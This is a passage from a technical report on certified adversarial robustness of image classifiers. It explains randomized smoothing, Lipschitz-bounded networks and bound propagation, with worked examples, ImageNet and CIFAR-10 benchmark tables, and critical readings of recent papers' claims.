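1. It classified 100 noisy copies and took the most common label as its candidate.
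2. It classified 100,000 new noisy copies and counted the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, it calculated a lower bound on the candidate's true share of the vote, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true share was lower.
4. If the bound was above one half, it returned the label and a radius. Otherwise it abstained.

The second batch has to be new because a label that won the first vote partly by luck would otherwise look stronger than it is.

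The radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where pA is the winning label's share of the vote and pB is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. On a bell curve, 99% of values lie below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

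The program can only estimate the true shares, so it uses a lower bound on pA. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat", that bound is about 98.9%. The program conservatively counts all the other votes as going to a single runner-up, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) and gives a radius of about 1.15.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. Noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194 on a 224 by 224 pixel image.

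Mathias Lécuyer and others introduced the method slightly before this formula, as PixelDP, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy is a way of adding noise to statistics about a database so that changing one person's record hardly affects the result. PixelDP treats pixels like those records, adding a layer of noise to the network and averaging the scores over repeated runs. The resulting guarantee was valid but much weaker than necessary. For the shares in the example, Lécuyer's formula gives a radius of only 0.28.

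### Why the majority holds

The noisy copies of a picture form a cloud around it. When an attacker changes the picture, the cloud moves by the same amount, and some copies may cross into a region where the classifier gives another label. The proof has to bound how many votes "cat" can lose this way, given only that it had 99% of them before the move.

"Cat" loses the most votes if the boundary between the labels is flat and lies at right angles to the attacker's change. Only the distance along that one direction then matters, and the cloud looks like an ordinary bell curve from the side. Since 99% of it lies on the "cat" side, the boundary is 2.33σ from the centre. Each step towards the boundary uses up some of that distance, and "cat" keeps its majority until the centre reaches it. For σ = 0.5, the shares are:

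| Size of the attacker's change (ℓ2) | Smallest possible share for "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% |
| 1.0 | 62.8% |
| 1.16 | 50.0% |
| 1.25 | 43.1% |

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone, because a classifier with this flat boundary would produce the same shares and change its label just beyond R.

The "cat or dog" model from the start of this report has such a boundary. Its picture with a total of +1 lies 0.90 from the boundary in ℓ2, and, apart from sampling error, smoothing certifies exactly 0.90 whatever σ is. The smoothed model gives the same labels as the original, so smoothing adds no robustness to it. Smoothing can make deep networks much more robust, but the certified radius may be smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose smoothed label is the same everywhere,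 although the formula certifies a radius close to zero.

### A ceiling set by the number of samples

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. The true share could still be slightly below 100%. If it is p, the chance of n unanimous votes is pⁿ, and setting this equal to the failure probability of 0.001 gives the lower bound:

p = 0.001^(1/n), so R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

For 100,000 samples, p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, however sure the model is. More samples raise this limit very slowly:

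| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

The practical way to certify a larger radius is to add more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. A network trained without such noise mislabels most of them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same amount of noise.

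### ImageNet results up to 2022

In 2020 Hadi Salman and others proposed denoised smoothing, which removes the noise before classification so that the votes can come from an ordinary classifier. Their denoisers left a lot of room for improvement. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced them with a public diffusion model and put it in front of a public ImageNet classifier, without retraining either model.

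These are the same two steps as in DiffPure, but with thousands of votes and a certificate. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one classifier and doesn't refer to any attack, so the problems with computing gradients through purifiers don't affect it.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
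| PixelDP | 16% (33%) | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| Salman's denoised smoothing | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | – | – |
| Ensemble of noise-trained networks | 57.0% (65.6%) | 44.6% (57.0%) | 28.6% (44.6%) | 21.2% (38.6%) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

(The summary table in Cohen's paper pairs the 19% with a clean accuracy of 57%, but the detailed results show that it belongs to the noisier model with 44%.)

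Carlini and colleagues say that they beat every earlier certified defence on ImageNet at radii up to 2, but their table lists DRT about one point higher at that radius, with 30.4% certified accuracy. They tested only 1,000 images, so a one-point difference means little. At a radius of 3, their method is clearly worse than the best noise-trained networks. They suspect that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model generates content that was not in the original image and that points to the wrong class.

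For the same reason, they remove the noise in a single step. Diffusion models usually take a series of steps, which gives sharper pictures, but each step adds fresh noise and the model fills in details that were not in the original. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a sampler that adds no fresh noise raised accuracy from 71.6% with one step to 73.1%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

Diffusion models also benefit from training on many noise levels. On the same task, a denoiser trained only at σ = 0.5 gave 60.1% accuracy, while one with standard diffusion training gave 72.3%.

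### Stronger noise for some pictures

The last row of the table combines three systems with different noise levels. With σ = 0.25, Carlini's system certified 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 but nothing at 1.0, because 10,000 samples limit the radius to 0.8. With σ = 1.0, it certified 29.5% at a radius of 2.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5. An operator has to choose one noise level for all pictures.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level σ depend on the image. The smoothing proof assumes the same σ for the original and altered images, but an attacker who changes the image might also change σ. They therefore use a second smoothed model to choose σ and certify that choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the failure probabilities add up. They also checked their proofs in Lean. The table compares their ImageNet model with their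 own runs of Carlini's method.

| Noise level | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for all pictures | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| σ = 1.0 for all pictures | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The new method gives one model that certifies some pictures at every radius, but at each radius one of the fixed noise levels does better. The advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% in the paper's abstract are relative improvements, not percentage points, over an earlier method that also varies the noise. The comparison does not include the fixed levels. None of these figures exceeds those of 2022 at the same radius.

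Other recent figures are much higher but may measure something else. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) describes UCAN, a method that gives each pixel its own noise level and so certifies a stretched region instead of a ball. Suppose the noise has a multiplier of 0.5 for one colour value and 2 for another, and the usual formula gives a radius of 1. An attacker who changes only the second value must change it by more than 2 to leave the region, but one who changes only the first needs little more than 0.5. The guarantee against all ℓ2 changes is only 0.5, because the smallest multiplier sets the limit.

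*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) lists UCAN at 74.0% on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 1.0, where Carlini's fine-tuned system certified 35.5%. This would be a major advance if the radius were the ordinary one, so it is worth checking whether the 74.0% figure describes a ball or a stretched region.

### What a certified answer costs

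Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture and 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture on a consumer graphics card. Carlini's larger models are slower. On an A100 data-centre processor, they handled 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini's paper gives 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate from 10,000 copies therefore takes over four hours if this is the time for each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

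Smoothing needs even more computing resources when a model labels every pixel, as a self-driving car's vision system may do. The method must store votes for every pixel, and the chance that at least one certificate is wrong rises with the number of pixels. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites a smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds and 153,600 noisy copies per image. The paper's own certificates, which come from a network with a known Lipschitz constant, took less than 0.1 seconds for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image.

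A system that only needs a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen's ImageNet model answered in 0.15 seconds and classified 65% of pictures correctly, but abstained on 12%. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on pictures it would have got wrong.

An attacker can make abstentions much more common without leaving the certified radius. In the worked example, a change of length 1.0 could reduce the share for "cat" to 62.8%. "Cat" would still have the majority, but a vote of 63 to 37 is too close for a system that allows a 0.1% chance of error, so the system would abstain. With 1,000 copies and the same shares, it would answer. An operator who cannot run more copies therefore needs a safe way to handle abstentions, such as passing the picture to a person.

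The other main drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. Carlini's ImageNet classifier gets 88.6% of them right without smoothing. With smoothing, its clean accuracy fell to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes the same trade-off and states that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks.

The certificates are also only probably correct. At a failure probability of 0.1%, as many as 1,000 in a million may give too large a radius. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depends on the failure probability, so an operator can reduce this risk by setting a lower one.

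### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing gives poor protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Covering the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget requires an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 1.6 to reach that radius, more than one and a half times the difference between black and white. Even at that noise level, all the noisy copies would have to get the same label.

On CIFAR-10, a smoothed model needs a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover all ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Sun's model certifies 8.8% of pictures at a radius of 1.75, while the best adversarially trained model has 75% robust accuracy at 8/255. The 75% was tested but not proved, so the gap doesn't show which model is more robust. Still, smoothing offers very little to an operator who needs a guarantee against ℓ∞ changes.

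Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved a lower bound on the noise needed by any method that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every possible base classifier. For 99% of the pixels, the typical size of the noise must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of inputs. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many inputs as a 32 by 32 image, so by this rule it needs about seven times as much noise for the same ℓ∞ radius. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each pixel, and found that Gaussian noise is close to the best possible as the dimension grows.

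Larger pictures can tolerate more noise, which partly offsets this limit. Cohen and colleagues considered a classifier that first averages each block of 2 by 2 pixels. Averaging four independent random changes halves their typical size, so the classifier can tolerate twice as much noise and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. However, converting to ℓ∞ divides the radius by the square root of the number of inputs, and the larger picture has four times as many. The two effects cancel, so the ℓ∞ guarantee is the same as for the smaller picture.

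### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues propose replacing the thousands of noisy copies with a calculation. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing or LBS, needs no training on noisy pictures, and they report that it is both faster and far more robust than ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, it cut the time per certificate for one network from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, measured on a data-centre processor:

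| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, no noise training | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 s |
| Ordinary smoothing, noise training | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 s |
| LBS, no noise training | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 s |

LBS runs the network once on the clean picture and computes the network's slopes there. It assumes that the network, up to its last layer, is linear around the picture, so Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes roughly Gaussian noise in the class scores. The "Laplace bridge" converts these noisy scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. LBS draws 100,000 samples from it, counts how often each class has the highest probability, and puts the resulting lower bound on pA into Cohen's formula.

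The result is not a guarantee, because Cohen's theorem needs a lower bound on how often the real network gives the label under noise, and LBS bounds how often the approximation gives it. More samples bring the estimate closer to the approximation's frequency, which may be far from the network's. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the Dirichlet step, but it applies only when the class scores vary little, and they never subtract that error from pA. They give no limit for the error of treating the network as linear. They justify that step for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

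The paper's own table shows how large the error can be. To certify a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5, the correct label needs at least 97.7% of the votes, and LBS estimates that it has them on 75.2% of the pictures. Ordinary smoothing, which counted the votes of a network trained in the same way, confirmed a majority for the correct label on only 8.4%. If both rows used the same network and pictures, as the paper's description suggests, the LBS bound is false for about two-thirds of the test set. On ImageNet, the LBS figure at a radius of 1.0 is 46.5%, while ordinary smoothing without noise training confirmed the correct label for 0.4%.

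The certificate would still be invalid if the approximation were treated as the classifier. The proof moves the noise while keeping the classifier fixed, but LBS builds a new approximation for every picture, so the approximation for the original picture gives no information about the one for the attacked version.

Relying on slopes also makes LBS vulnerable to gradient masking. In the earlier example of a defence that rounds its input to the nearest tenth, the score at x = 0.62 was positive, meaning "cat", and the slope was 0. The label changes at 0.55, only 0.07 away. With σ = 0.1, ordinary smoothing would label 75.8% of the noisy copies "cat" and certify a radius of 0.07, apart from sampling error. If LBS treats the rounding as part of the network and the last layer's weights as fixed, the zero slope implies that noise has no effect. LBS would then report a radius of 0.38, the largest that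 100,000 samples allow, and its certificate would wrongly cover the "dog" inputs from 0.24 up to 0.55.

Noise training slightly lowered LBS's reported accuracy, although it greatly improves ordinary smoothing. Lin and colleagues explain that their approximation fits noise-trained networks less well. LBS may still be useful for quickly estimating which images lie close to a boundary, but an engineer should test its figures with attacks, as with any defence that lacks a certificate.

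## Proving robustness from the network's weights

Two families of methods calculate from the network's weights how much its scores can change. They use no noise, so their certificates are proofs with no failure probability, whereas randomised smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies of each picture and leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much a change to the input can grow on its way to the output, and researchers mostly use them for ℓ2 certificates. Bound propagation tracks the range of values each neuron can take, and researchers mostly use it for ℓ∞ certificates.

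### How a change grows from layer to layer

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the size of a change in its input. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can increase it at most sixfold. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper limit, L, on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

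For an ordinary network this limit is far too high to be useful. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The error compounds with depth. If each of 56 layers had a constant of 2, the product would be about 7 × 10¹⁶.

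The true Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is also large. Brau and colleagues examined ResNet-56, a standard classifier, on one CIFAR-10 picture. Its margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, was 10.2, but a change with an ℓ2 length of about 0.07 reduced it to zero, so even a perfect calculation could not certify a radius above about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a much smaller margin on the same picture but a certified radius of about 0.24. Dividing all of ResNet-56's scores by a large number would not help, because its margin and Lipschitz constant would shrink by the same factor.

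The certificate for a network with a known L is

radius = margin / (√2 · L)

As with the certified detector, a change of length r can narrow the margin by at most √2·L·r. The factor is √2 because the attacker's best option is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by L·r/√2 each. With a margin of 0.3 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.3/1.414, or 0.212. That exceeds 36/255 (0.141), the most common test radius for these networks, but not the next one, 72/255 (0.282).

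The calculation takes a single run of the network, since the margin comes from its ordinary output. But ordinary training doesn't encourage large margins once L is fixed at 1. Certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, so developers typically subtract about that much from the correct class's score during training. The loss is then low only if the correct class leads by at least this margin.

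### Layers that preserve length

The simplest way to give a layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 is to divide its weights by the largest factor by which it stretches any change in its input. The layer then shrinks changes in every direction that it had stretched less. If each of ten layers halves changes in some direction, together they shrink them about a thousandfold, so a difference between cats and dogs that lies in that direction hardly affects the scores. The certificates are still valid, but they cover only tiny changes to the input.

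Orthogonal matrices avoid this overestimate because they only rotate or reflect their input. Every change keeps its length, so multiplying their constants gives exactly 1. The steps between the matrices must not lengthen changes either. ReLU, the usual choice, never lengthens a change, but it replaces negative values with 0, which erases the differences between them. Many Lipschitz-bounded networks instead sort pairs of values or take absolute values, which loses less information.

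Ordinary training steps would soon make the weight matrices non-orthogonal. Some developers add a penalty that pulls the weights back, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal. Others pass freely trained weights through a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. This adds computation to every training step, although the code library *Orthogonium* (2026) reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with ordinary layers on benchmarks such as ImageNet. A third group changes the training algorithm so that each step keeps the weight matrix orthogonal.

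### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, changed the training algorithm and built networks with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had 32 million or fewer. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix X by a small rotation:

X_new = X · exp(A), where exp(A) ≈ I + A + ½A²

I is the identity matrix, and A is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A), so exp(A) is a rotation. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but large networks train in small steps, so a few terms of its power series are enough.

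The number of terms matters because errors accumulate. For a rotation by 0.01 radians, using only I + A lengthens every vector by 0.005%. After 10,000 steps in the same direction, the vectors are 65% too long. Including ½A² reduces the total error to about 0.001%. LipNeXt uses more terms for larger steps, and after each pass through the training data it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

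An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, and most do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution within one channel (one grid of values in the network's internal representation of the picture), with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight of +1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the results with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

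The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii, with and without extra training pictures from a diffusion model.

| Model | Parameters | Extra pictures | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
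| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The extra images raised certified accuracy more than the new design did. They improved BRONet by 7.7 points at a radius of 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255. With the same kind of extra images, the largest LipNeXt beat BRONet by 3.4 and 1.3 points at those radii, using over seven times as many parameters.

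The billion-parameter models are for ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so each row below describes two networks.

| Model | Parameters | Extra pictures | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
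| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues describe the gains in certified accuracy as 8 points at radius 1.0 and 3 points at 36/255. The 8-point gain is over a network about one-fortieth the size of LipNeXt. The 3-point gain leaves out the BRONet trained on extra images, which LipNeXt beat by only 0.5 points, though without using extra images itself. The improvement in clean accuracy is clearer. The larger LipNeXt model did slightly better than the smaller one on every measure.

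Smoothing is still far ahead at the larger radius. Carlini's diffusion-based system certified 54.3% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, with 77.1% clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing is too slow and that even a 0.1% error rate is too high where security is critical. The speed objection is stronger, since operators can lower the error rate with little extra computation.

Massena and colleagues measured the same trade-off on street scenes. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, their Lipschitz-bounded network certified the correct label for 81.8% of pixels in about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing an ordinary network certified 83.1% but took about a minute. At a radius of 0.17, the Lipschitz-bounded network certified 77.3% and smoothing certified 84.8%.

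Lipschitz bounds also don't suit transformers, the design behind today's language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, and the slope of such a product, like that of x², has no upper limit. Researchers have built bounded-slope substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those above.

### Passing an interval through a neuron

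Bound propagation works with ordinary ReLU networks and starts from the ℓ∞ budget. Take a neuron with inputs 0.5 and 0.4, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Its total is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, and ReLU leaves this unchanged because it is positive. Now let an attacker change each input by up to 0.1:

| | First input | Second input | Total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
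| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Highest total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.4. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates an interval like this for every neuron, using each layer's intervals as the inputs to the next. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no attack within the budget can change the label.

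Interval bounds don't account for how neurons depend on each other. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights as the first but a bias of −0.2. If z is the first neuron's total, the second neuron's total is always z + 0.3, which lies between 0.1 and 0.7. The lower bound on the margin, the second output minus the first, is then 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which is too low to certify the label. But no single input gives the second neuron its lowest value and the first its highest.

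CROWN, a method by Huan Zhang and others, keeps track of these connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. For totals from −0.2 to 0.4, ReLU's output never rises above the line ⅔(z + 0.2), which joins its two end points. The margin is therefore at least

(z + 0.3) − ⅔(z + 0.2) = z/3 + 1/6

This is smallest at z = −0.2, where it equals 0.1, so CROWN certifies the label. The bound is exact in this small example. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up, so CROWN may also fail to certify a label that no attack can change.

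### Why exact verification is slow

A complete verifier closes these gaps by splitting each uncertain ReLU into two cases. In the example, if z is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the margin is z + 0.3, which is at least 0.1. If z is positive, the first neuron outputs z and the margin is exactly 0.3. The true minimum margin is therefore 0.1.

Each case is easy to check because the network is linear within it, but the number of cases doubles with every neuron whose interval includes zero. Fifty such neurons give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Modern verifiers use branch and bound. They compute CROWN-style bounds first, split a neuron only if the bounds are too weak, and drop every branch they can already prove safe.

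Guy Katz and others showed in 2017 that no fast method of proving robustness is likely to work for every network. Their argument uses the fact that ReLU neurons can compute logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is "and", because it is 1 only when both are 1. "Not" is 1 − a, and "or" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). A network can therefore represent any logical formula, and some input pushes its output past a threshold exactly when the formula can be true. (The full proof also handles inputs between 0 and 1.) Deciding whether a formula can be true is the classic NP-complete problem. A solution is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. Searching for an adversarial example in a ReLU network is NP-complete for the same reason.

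Researchers give the verifier a time limit for each image and count any image it doesn't finish as not certified. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), verifying one method's best networks on CIFAR-10 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. Both limits gave the same picture of the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

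### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Adversarial training minimises the loss that PGD finds, which may be lower than the true worst case. Interval training instead minimises the loss calculated from the intervals, which cannot be lower than the worst case. This keeps the network's intervals narrow, which makes proofs easy, but it also rules out many weights that would have improved accuracy.

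Networks trained on CROWN's tighter bounds usually do worse than those trained on looser intervals. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the intervals' relative smoothness. With tighter bounds, the loss jumps more as the weights change, so it is harder to minimise. Researchers therefore mostly train with intervals and use the tighter bounds for verification.

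Recent methods mix the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average:

loss = α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (PGD loss)

In an earlier example, the worst change raised the loss to 3.0, but PGD found only 1.2. If the intervals gave 9.0, α = 0.1 would give a combined loss of 0.1 × 9.0 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.98. The combined loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit, but the certificate doesn't depend on it, because a verifier checks the finished network.

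SABR uses intervals for only a small region around the adversarial example that PGD finds. Two newer methods add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already been through ordinary adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal values. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the new network to give an attacked picture the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

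The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two ℓ∞ budgets, as Melis and colleagues list them.

| Method | Clean / certified at 2/255 | Clean / certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
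| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT's half-point lead is too small to show which method is best. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times and averaged 64.43%, with an uncertainty of about a quarter of a point. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own set-up, it reached only 59.80%, and they think the different teacher was the main reason. Their comparison also leaves out the networks of Kaulen and colleagues, who tuned the older methods more thoroughly and raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy by more than a point each.

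All of these figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues say researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, every method they tried did worse on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely risen for years. *Certified Training* (2022), the paper that introduced SABR, reported 35.1%, up from about 28% for two earlier mixed methods. But plain interval training now reaches 35.28% with good settings, and the newer methods in the table improve on that by at most 0.56 points. They improve clean accuracy more, by up to 6.6 points.

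SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network built for ℓ∞, leads at 8/255. Each neuron shifts its inputs, sorts them by size, and sums them using weights whose absolute values total at most 1. If no input changes by more than ε, the output cannot change by more than ε. The certified ℓ∞ radius is half the margin, because the top score can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε. The 40.39% comes from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) and is the best of eight runs, whose median was 40.08%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised it to 41.78% by adding generated training images. This still appears to be the record, since De Palma (2026) and Melis and colleagues (2026) both name SortNet as the strongest at this budget.

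### Certified and tested accuracy compared

These are the leading models on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Tested (AutoAttack) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (adversarial training) | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| SortNet with generated pictures | about 55% | – | 41.78% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

SortNet misclassifies about 45% of unaltered images, while MeanSparse misclassifies only 25% under AutoAttack. An operator who wants the fewest total mistakes should therefore prefer MeanSparse unless much stronger attacks are likely. Such attacks would have to lower MeanSparse's robust accuracy by more than 33 points to bring it below the accuracy SortNet guarantees.

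The gap could mean that good networks are hard to prove robust, or that networks built for proofs really are weaker. Attacking and certifying the same network separates these explanations. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 39.4 points below MeanSparse's tested accuracy, and the results of Melis and colleagues allow a rough breakdown:

- AD-CERT's own network scored 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% with the verifier. Loose bounds can therefore explain at most 0.85 points.
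- Its teacher, which has the same design but no interval training, scored 41.99% under AutoAttack. Training for provability therefore cost about 5.3 points of tested robustness, as well as almost 20 points of clean accuracy.
- The remaining 33.3 points separate this teacher from MeanSparse, which is a much larger network and had far more training data.

So nearly all of the gap comes from weaker networks. AutoAttack found real adversarial examples for most of the pictures that AD-CERT classified correctly but could not certify, so a better verifier could not certify those pictures either.

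Loose bounds still matter because they are the reason for using such networks. De Palma tried to certify an adversarially trained teacher that had 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. The verifier had up to ten minutes per image and certified none of the first 500. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to about 42%, and all of that uncertainty comes from the limits of the proof method and the attacks. Larger networks are even harder to certify because the intervals widen with every layer.

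More data has also helped certified networks less than adversarially trained ones at this budget. Generated images added only 1.39 points to SortNet's certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255, which would explain why SortNet does better.

Certified training compares better at smaller perturbation budgets. At 2/255, AD-CERT's network had 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% verified accuracy, while its teacher had 72.41% under AutoAttack. A developer limited to a network of this size would give up about seven points of robust accuracy and 9.5 points of clean accuracy to get a proof.

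Lipschitz bounds become looser at larger radii too. When Massena and colleagues attacked a Lipschitz-bounded network that labels every pixel, the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy grew with the radius. This is partly because the certificate allows for every change to the scores up to the Lipschitz limit, including changes that no altered picture could produce. On the same network, smoothing certified more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did once smoothing used over 1,000 noisy copies.

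### Certified mistakes, other norms and faulty code

A certified label is stable but can still be wrong. Of every 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the largest LipNeXt network for a radius of 36/255 labels 570 correctly and certifies 412 of those. Some of the 430 wrong labels may also have margins large enough to be certified. If 100 did, about one in five certified answers would be wrong. Published certified accuracy excludes these cases because researchers know the true labels of their test pictures, but an operator who receives a new picture sees only the label and the radius.

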